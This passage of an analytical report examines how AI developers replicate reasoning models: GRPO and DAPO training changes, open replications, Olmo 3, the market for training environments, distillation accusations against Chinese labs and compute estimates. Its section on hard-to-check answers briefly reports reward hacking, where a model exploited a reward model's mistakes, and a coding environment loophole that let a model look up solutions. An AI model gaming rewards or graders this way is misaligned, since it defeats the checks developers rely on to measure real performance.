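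Plain GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Training therefore did too little to reinforce good long answers or discourage rambling ones. The team's version averages over all tokens at once. This added only one point, but Yu and colleagues report that it made training more stable.

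The largest gain came from dynamic sampling, which deals with the questions that teach the model nothing. The team discarded every question whose 16 sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

When a model generates 16 answers to a question, the chance that at least one is correct is almost 100% for a question it normally gets right half the time, but only 28% for one it gets right 2% of the time.

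The final score of 50 beat DeepSeek's 47 in half as many training steps, although each step needed more sampled answers. Yu and colleagues released their code and their 17,000 mathematics problems. They had rewritten the problems so every answer was a whole number, because a program can easily misread a formula. If the answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version asked for 11 + 2 + 6, which is 19.

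The total gain of 20 points is convincing, but the gains from individual changes are less so. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the team averaged 32 attempts at each. Chance alone could give those 960 attempts a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Each change's gain also depends on the order in which the team added the changes, so dynamic sampling might have added less if it had come first.

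Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper omitted critical details, and other groups had similar trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. But the 17-point gap between plain GRPO and DeepSeek's result may not be due only to what DeepSeek withheld, because the two teams also used different problems, learning rates and length limits.

The longer version of DeepSeek's paper supports their suspicion on one point. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10, so a token could become up to 11 times as likely in one round. DeepSeek warns there that a low value makes the model worse. ByteDance's team had apparently rediscovered a milder form of something DeepSeek already knew. The team took about two months after R1's release to find this and the other changes. ByteDance is rich and has experienced researchers, so a less experienced group might have needed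 longer.

### How far the other replications got

The replications differed greatly in ambition. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. In TinyZero, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for less than $30 began to correct its own mistakes on arithmetic and logic puzzles. The project reproduced this behaviour of R1-Zero, but nothing like its performance.

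The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists five projects, including DAPO, that started from the same Qwen2.5-32B base model. They scored between 48.1 and 60.4 on AIME 2024, all above DeepSeek's 47. Groups that failed were less likely to publish, but five successes within about 100 days show that the algorithm wasn't a lasting obstacle.

None of the five came close to R1's score of 79.8, and their base model had less than a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters. Larger companies did better with models of their own. By the time of the survey, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had scored 85.7 and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 86.7. This resembles what happened after GPT-3, when several companies surpassed the model without trying to copy it exactly. OpenAI had also improved its models and still led, with o4-mini scoring 93.4.

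The replications started from other developers' base models, mostly Alibaba's. The results are harder to interpret because Alibaba has not published its pretraining data. If the data included the test problems, reinforcement learning might only have helped the model recall them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which contaminated models improved about as much with meaningless rewards as with correct ones. One of the five projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.1 on AIME 2024 but only 36.0 on AIME 2025, an exam held after the release of its base model, though the newer exam may simply have been harder for it. The comparison between plain GRPO and DAPO is less vulnerable to this problem because both runs started from the same model.

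Followers also had to learn which problems to train on. Ji and colleagues sorted problems into three levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. At the start of training, the model's average reward was 0.58 on the easiest set and 0.17 on the hardest. It learned best from the easiest set, probably because it solved those problems often enough for training to compare good answers with bad ones. The same problems would be too easy for a larger model, so a follower with a leader's complete problem set would still have to sort it again for its own model.

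### What a fully open recipe can match

By the end of 2025, followers could get the whole recipe from one release instead of piecing it together from separate papers. Ettinger and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. Olmo 3's post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning that uses both checkable rewards and other kinds.

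The release includes the intermediate results that groups trying to reproduce a model usually lack. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for example, compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from different stages and training routes. The route for the Instruct model used about 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Another group can follow the same route and compare its model with the original after each stage. However, the recipe still depends partly on closed models, because some of the fine-tuning examples came from OpenAI's models.

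Ettinger and colleagues compared their strongest model, Olmo 3.1 Think, with others of about 32 billion parameters, including R1-Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 | R1-Distill | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 80.6 | 80.8 | 70.3 | 15.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 | 13.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
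| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 | 36.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 69.1 | 75.6 | 26.2 | 81.9 |

Olmo matched or beat Qwen 3 in mathematics and was far better at following precise instructions. It did worse in programming, science and general requests. Post-training may not explain all of these shortfalls, because Olmo had trained on only about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3.

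The older models show even more clearly that mathematics scores are a poor guide to everyday usefulness. Qwen 2.5 solved only 15.7% of the AIME 2024 problems but had the best AlpacaEval score of the four, while R1-Distill solved 70.3% and had the worst. AlpacaEval is an imperfect measure, since its judge is a language model, but a follower can't assume that a model good at mathematics will also answer ordinary requests well.

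Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Post-training took about 9 of those days and cost at most about $440,000 at the Olmo team's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The 56 days don't include the extra reinforcement learning done later for version 3.1, or most of the research behind the training recipe, which the team had already worked out.

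These figures and R1's reported costs suggest that chips aren't the main obstacle to repeating this kind of post-training if a rival already has a good base model, which costs much more to build.

### Where the answers are hard to check

The methods that spread after R1 work best when a program can check the answer quickly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they used little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 solved 49.2% of the repairs in SWE-Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a much smaller gain than on AIME, where the score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%.

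Tasks such as writing have no reliable checker. A reward model can stand in for one, but the model being trained may learn to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained for too long with its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. The right stopping point depends on the reward model, so a rival using a different one has to find its own.

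To train an AI agent, a developer also needs an environment where the agent can practise, such as a copy of a website or a folder of program code. The agent needs tasks too, each with a grader that decides whether it has succeeded. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published a report through Epoch AI based on accounts from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. They describe creating good environments and tasks as a key bottleneck in a market that is still largely hidden from public view.

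The people they consulted gave these prices:

- A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering.
- A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.
- Exclusive rights to tasks or environments cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

At the usual prices, 17,000 agent tasks would cost $3.4 million to $34 million. DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems are free to download.

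These sums are large for a university but small for a leading lab. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A well-funded follower could afford many environments. Some sellers license the same ones to several labs, so unless a leader buys exclusive rights, its rivals can train on the same tasks even if no lab publishes anything.

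Quality is probably harder to buy. In one coding environment, a model could look up later versions of the program, which already contained the solution. Builders need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Several people Barber and Denain consulted found it harder to manage task writers and check their work than to find experts. Some of those consulted sell environments, so they have a reason to stress how hard the work is. But DeepSeek's experience with its own reward model also suggests reliable graders are hard to make.

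Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several people wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts, and one suggested replacing a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Mathematics tasks are easy to make, but one founder said that skill in mathematics transfers less well to other work. Another founder said that trailing labs tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

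Leading labs can also reuse what they have already bought. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites for training agents, at about $20,000 each. OpenAI can use them again for later models, and it feeds records of earlier attempts back into training. Three hundred copies would cost a follower only about $6 million, but it would not have those records.

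Some companies are trying to make environments more widely available. In *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) presented the startup Prime Intellect's public hub for sharing environments and its software for building them and training on them. The company reported using its tools to post-train a model with more than 100 billion parameters on 500 chips. These tools let newcomers avoid much of the engineering, just as free software for large-scale training helped the groups that followed GPT-3.

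Other training material comes from customers. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can build tasks from how people use its product, according to Barber and Denain. A new company with few users has no such data, and other companies have little reason to share theirs.

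## Evidence on learning from a rival model's outputs

A company that lacks expert-written answers, practice tasks or customer data can get substitutes by sending questions to a rival's model and training its own model on the replies. This is distillation, with the rival's model as the teacher and the company's own as the student. Experiments show that it works very well for some skills. People disagree about whether it explains much of the recent progress of Chinese AI developers, and no published experiment has settled this.

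### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In that version, the student sees the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model, the student learns by minimising this quantity at each token:

loss with visible probabilities = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

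Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and 4% to everything else. The student learns the answer and also that Sydney is the most likely mistake.

Companies that sell access to a closed model generally return only its text, so the student sees one token, w, at each point:

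loss with text only = −log q(w)

The teacher model generates each token about as often as its probabilities imply, so over many samples the average loss on its text equals the loss on its full probabilities. Text carries the same information with more noise, and a rival that can't see the probabilities can partly compensate by collecting more text. But long answers to the same prompt soon diverge, so the student's training data rarely contains two continuations of the same passage.

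Access to the teacher's token probabilities also allows a more efficient method, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. DeepSeek used this token-by-token scoring to merge its specialist models into V4. Alibaba reported that distilling its large Qwen3 model into smaller ones this way took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). A follower can use this method with any open-weight teacher, but not with a closed model that returns only text.

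The text a leader's model writes can by itself replace much of the post-training data that leaders keep private. A leader may have paid experts to write example solutions, then used reinforcement learning to improve on them. Its model's answers reflect both, and a follower can collect those answers without knowing how the leader trained the model. The follower can also use the leader's model to grade its own model's work, clean up existing data or invent new tasks. The follower still needs its own base model and a good set of questions.

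The most valuable text for a rival to learn from is the teacher model's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning partly for this reason, and fear of distillation probably also led Google to hide Gemini's, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

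Their main dataset covered a broad range of requests, combining about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. For a narrow dataset, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions test.

About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and factual recall, the models trained on the broad dataset did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

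| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow dataset closed 36% of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one, so copying one skill was much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

The crowdworkers had mostly rewarded style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when it answered a second time, 83%. The imitators sounded as confident as ChatGPT but got more facts wrong, and people without expertise in a subject often missed the errors.

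Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. Their imitation data contained roughly a thousandth as much text as a base model's pretraining data, which they thought was far too little to add much knowledge. They had tried only simple fine-tuning, and noted that a follower might do better by using the teacher model's judgements in reinforcement learning.

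The results in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also imply that imitation should become more useful as followers' base models improve. The paper says that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's style and behaviour without paying for its own fine-tuning data. Several followers now train very large base models, so the failures of a 13-billion-parameter model in 2023 are a poor guide to what they can gain from imitation.

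### What written reasoning changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models using only the text of R1's reasoning. In the Olmo team's tests, the 32-billion-parameter version scored about 10 points higher on AIME 2024 than the best model from the five projects that applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model. Different teams ran these tests, but the gap is large. For a model of this size, learning from a stronger model's reasoning seems to have worked better than reinforcement learning.

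But the gain was narrow, since the same model did badly on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests. The ChatGPT imitators showed nearly the opposite pattern. They learned to produce answers that readers liked but didn't become more capable.

Distillation can work with very few examples. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 920 examples to train a model that reasoned better than both its base model and models trained by reinforcement learning alone. To find out why, they counted the words in the models' answers. The distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding remarks much more often. It also more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on its own progress.

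This suggests that the examples taught the model a way of working, and that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, since 920 examples can't contain much mathematics. But word counts don't prove that the new habits caused the improvement.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much a model gains from a rival's reasoning. It compares versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, trained either on questions and answers alone or on reasoning from commercial models. The scores are percentages on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), averaged over three training runs.

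| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The reasoning added about 50 points on the easier test and between 1 and 5 on the harder one. The untrained model scored under 1% on school problems, so low that it may have failed to give answers in the required form. If so, part of the 50-point gain reflects learning how to set out a solution. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full version, so a rival can still learn something from a company that shows users only summaries.

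Student models do not always learn best from the strongest teacher. In *TraceForge* (2026), a model rewrites the teacher's reasoning in a style familiar to the student. With the same questions and answers, students trained on the rewritten reasoning outscored those trained on the original by 3.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons. The only teacher for the models that wrote and checked the new reasoning was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow this use. A variant in which Qwen also wrote the final answers did about as well.

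In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert reports a similar experience from open projects, including Olmo 3, which he worked on. These projects have struggled to switch to the strongest available teacher models, and a smaller, less obvious teacher often works better. If this also holds for larger student models, losing access to the best American models may hurt a developer less than expected.

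### What the American companies disclosed

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, they did the following:

- **DeepSeek** collected reasoning on many kinds of task, had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and had it write replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.
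- **Moonshot AI**, which makes the Kimi models, concentrated on agents that use tools and computers, on coding and data analysis, and on understanding images.
- **MiniMax** concentrated on coding agents and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI and Google made similar reports that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, and Google said attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities had increased over the previous year. Toner describes Anthropic's report as the most detailed of the three.

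Another accusation came in June, when, according to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese labs and gave much higher totals for some of them.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
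|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu AI | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total |

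Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but outsiders can't check the account records behind that judgement. The total number of exchanges is also a poor measure of training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

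Some of the alleged uses go beyond copying answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and research model architectures, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, judge outputs and filter training data. Followers have found these parts of post-training the hardest to learn from papers.

On 8 September, three US security agencies made broader accusations than Anthropic had. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of distillation, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

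The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Both came out after that period, and well after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. This makes the advisory weak evidence about R1, though it doesn't show that the general accusation is wrong.

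None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US government, calling the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

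### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic says the rapid advances of the labs it accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models. It also says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not published the size of those gains. The company supports US limits on chip exports to China, and those limits would look less effective if Chinese labs had advanced mainly through their own ingenuity, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to distillation.

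Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, also says that Chinese efficiency did not come from engineering alone, but it acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much any campaign added. The three agencies infer distillation's importance from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies valued the data, but a company may spend heavily on something that gives it only a modest advantage.

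Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation and that it clearly helped Chinese developers. But she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they follow American developers so closely, because other factors, including their own innovation, matter at least as much. She also said that distillation can help with some stages of building a model but can't copy a whole one.

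Lambert tried to estimate the amount of data involved in February. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, so he thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Even so, he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training, for three reasons:

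- The teacher's answers mostly serve to start off a new skill. Developers then have to generate and filter more examples and run extensive reinforcement learning.
- In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computation. A rival's answers can't replace them.
- As developers do more reinforcement learning, the first examples account for a smaller share of the final performance.

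He expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Labs short of chips can also use it to buy extra computation, since the teacher model's owner runs the model.

The later disclosures weaken Lambert's argument where it relies on the totals being small. At his rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though much of that may be repetition because agents often resend the same text with every request. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was 80 times the total he dismissed. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on these totals.

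Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, also argues, more forcefully, that distilled examples give a model a start and that reinforcement learning produces the large gains. His main evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without such examples and nearly matched the finished R1 in mathematics. He thinks a lab without a rival's data could sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those, using some extra computation.

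R1-Zero is strong evidence for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but weaker evidence for code editing and general requests, where it did poorly. Its base model had also learned from web text that may have included answers from other companies' models. Millidge himself says that the harder problems in reinforcement learning include building varied environments and reliable graders. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba and Zhipu, Chinese labs were using Claude to help with those problems.

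Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and thinks that they use distillation to make up for a shortage of data. American labs buy expert answers from specialised companies. China has no comparable industry, and one team told Xu that the local suppliers it had tried were unreliable. Millidge similarly describes Western labs as distilling from human experts, and Chinese labs as distilling from Western labs because it is cheaper.

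Xu expects losing access to cause only a temporary setback, since a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chip-making equipment. He may be underestimating the difficulty, because American labs and their suppliers have found it hard to manage task writers and check their work.

He also argued that labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba's and Xiaomi's, needed distillation less because they could use data from the rest of the business. He noted that Anthropic had not accused them. Anthropic has since accused both, and it attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba. Having plenty of data evidently didn't stop a company from wanting Claude's outputs, although it might still cope better without them than a company with less data.

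An article from China's Fudan University, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accepts that distillation can be a shortcut but denies that it can replace innovation. It cites DeepSeek's attention methods, which reduce the cost of running a model and which developers can't learn to design from a rival's answers. This is a good argument about architecture and efficiency, but it doesn't establish how much of the models' skill at coding and agent tasks came from American outputs. The article also predicts that US countermeasures could make the late stages of training more expensive and cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, which implies that the outputs have some value.

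The Fudan article also accuses Americans of a double standard, because the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released that model's weights, so Cursor's further training of it differs from collecting a closed model's answers against its owner's terms. Stanford's Alpaca is a closer parallel, because it was trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

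Chinese models occasionally introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that partly supports him. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, Olmo 3 said in 7 of 8 samples that it worked for Anthropic, and after training on GPT-4o's answers it named OpenAI just as often. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such effect. Misidentifying itself can therefore be a sign that a model was distilled from a rival, but it doesn't show how much the model learned, and a model that names its own maker correctly may have learned from a rival too.

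### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to train the same base model with and without a rival's outputs. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) defines a measure of this kind for written reasoning:

usefulness = score after training with the reasoning − score after training without it

Both runs use the same questions, answers, starting weights, settings and number of updates, so the difference comes from the reasoning. The result applies to one student model and one test, and the same examples may help more or less with other students or tests.

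To find out how much Chinese labs depend on American models, a researcher would need a third run, using outputs from an open-weight model or the lab's own earlier models. A lab that lost access to Claude would presumably train on those outputs rather than on none. All three models should then go through the same reinforcement learning, because Lambert and Millidge expect that step to shrink the differences between them. If the model trained on Claude's outputs still led clearly at the end, that would strongly support Anthropic's view. The researcher could also measure how much extra compute the other two models needed to catch up. This would give a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance.

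The accused labs have the data to run this test at full scale but little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could publish its own experiments. Academic groups could try a smaller version with Olmo 3, whose released recipe includes examples written by OpenAI's models. They would replace those examples and repeat the post-training, which would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most. However, a result from a 32-billion-parameter model might not hold for one thirty times larger.

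In October, Anthropic said that early results from its new safeguards showed distillers getting 90 to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). This may also provide a rough test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. If most of their progress comes from it, their next generation of models should improve more slowly, especially at coding and agent tasks. But a slowdown could have other causes, such as a chip shortage, and labs could delay one by using data they had already saved or by distilling other models.

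## Estimates of the training compute a follower needs

A follower that learns from a rival's papers or outputs still has to train its own model. The compute it needs depends on which model it wants to match and how long it waits. Few developers publish their training compute, so estimates start from the handful of models whose size outsiders know.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind R1, is one of the best documented. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek gave the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives:

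6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about ten times GPT-3's training compute. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million.

The pretraining hours and the number of operations are consistent. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the H800's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the maximum is twice as high, so it used less than 35% of the chips' capacity. With 2,048 chips, pretraining took just under two months.

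The $5.6 million widely quoted as the price of a frontier model covers only the successful run. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The sum also omits salaries, any earlier failed runs, and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, although their owner can reuse them. If experiments and failures brought total compute to two to five times that of the final run, the range Cottier assumed for GPT-3, renting the chips would have cost $11 million to $28 million.

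So $5.6 million is roughly what a group would pay in rent if it already knew everything DeepSeek knew and made no mistakes.

### Anthropic's 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed more than leading American companies usually do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss. Anthropic also said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less". The 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, as a user on the forum LessWrong notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

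A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about thirty times the size of DeepSeek-V3's and ten times that of V4-Pro's. The time it takes is:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × maximum speed × utilisation)

The table assumes that chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, between DeepSeek's 35% and Meta's 47% for OPT-175B. Many developers used the H100 in 2023 and 2024. The B200 belongs to the next generation, and the H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

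| Nvidia chip | Maximum speed (16-bit operations per second) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 years | 196 days |
| H100 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 289 days | 29 days |
| B200 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 129 days | 13 days |

These times assume that training never stops and that the larger cluster runs as efficiently as the smaller one, which is hard to achieve. On H100s, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need almost four years to finish it.

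Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but the exceptions may be the strongest ones, so a follower can't conclude that 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to match the best Claude model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Fable and Mythos models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He reasons that matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP if it took 3 × 10²⁶ to train and methods have since become three times as efficient, but both of those figures are guesses.

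Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their figures, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If so, a follower without Anthropic's unpublished methods would need a larger training run to get the same result.

### How fast the requirement falls

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

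C(t) = C(0) ÷ gᵗ

Estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60, which makes a large difference to the compute a follower needs. The table applies each estimate to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Annual fall | Compute for a V3-level model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ |
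| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark scores of finished models | about 6 times | 9 × 10²² |
| MIRI, 2025, lower figure | cheapest model at a fixed level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times | 1.3 × 10²² |
| MIRI, 2025, higher figure | the same | about 60 times | 9 × 10²⁰ |

The lowest estimate comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied hundreds of historical language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their result as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. It also cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the 22,000-fold figure could be about ten times too high. Models with better methods also tended to have more compute, so a statistical analysis can easily credit the methods with some of the gains that came from compute.

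The study measured only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains from post-training. Those gains can occur with little change in pretraining loss. According to Anthropic figures reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured finished models instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F like this:

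capability = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can cut its compute by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k) and still reach the same capability. With their estimates this gives:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

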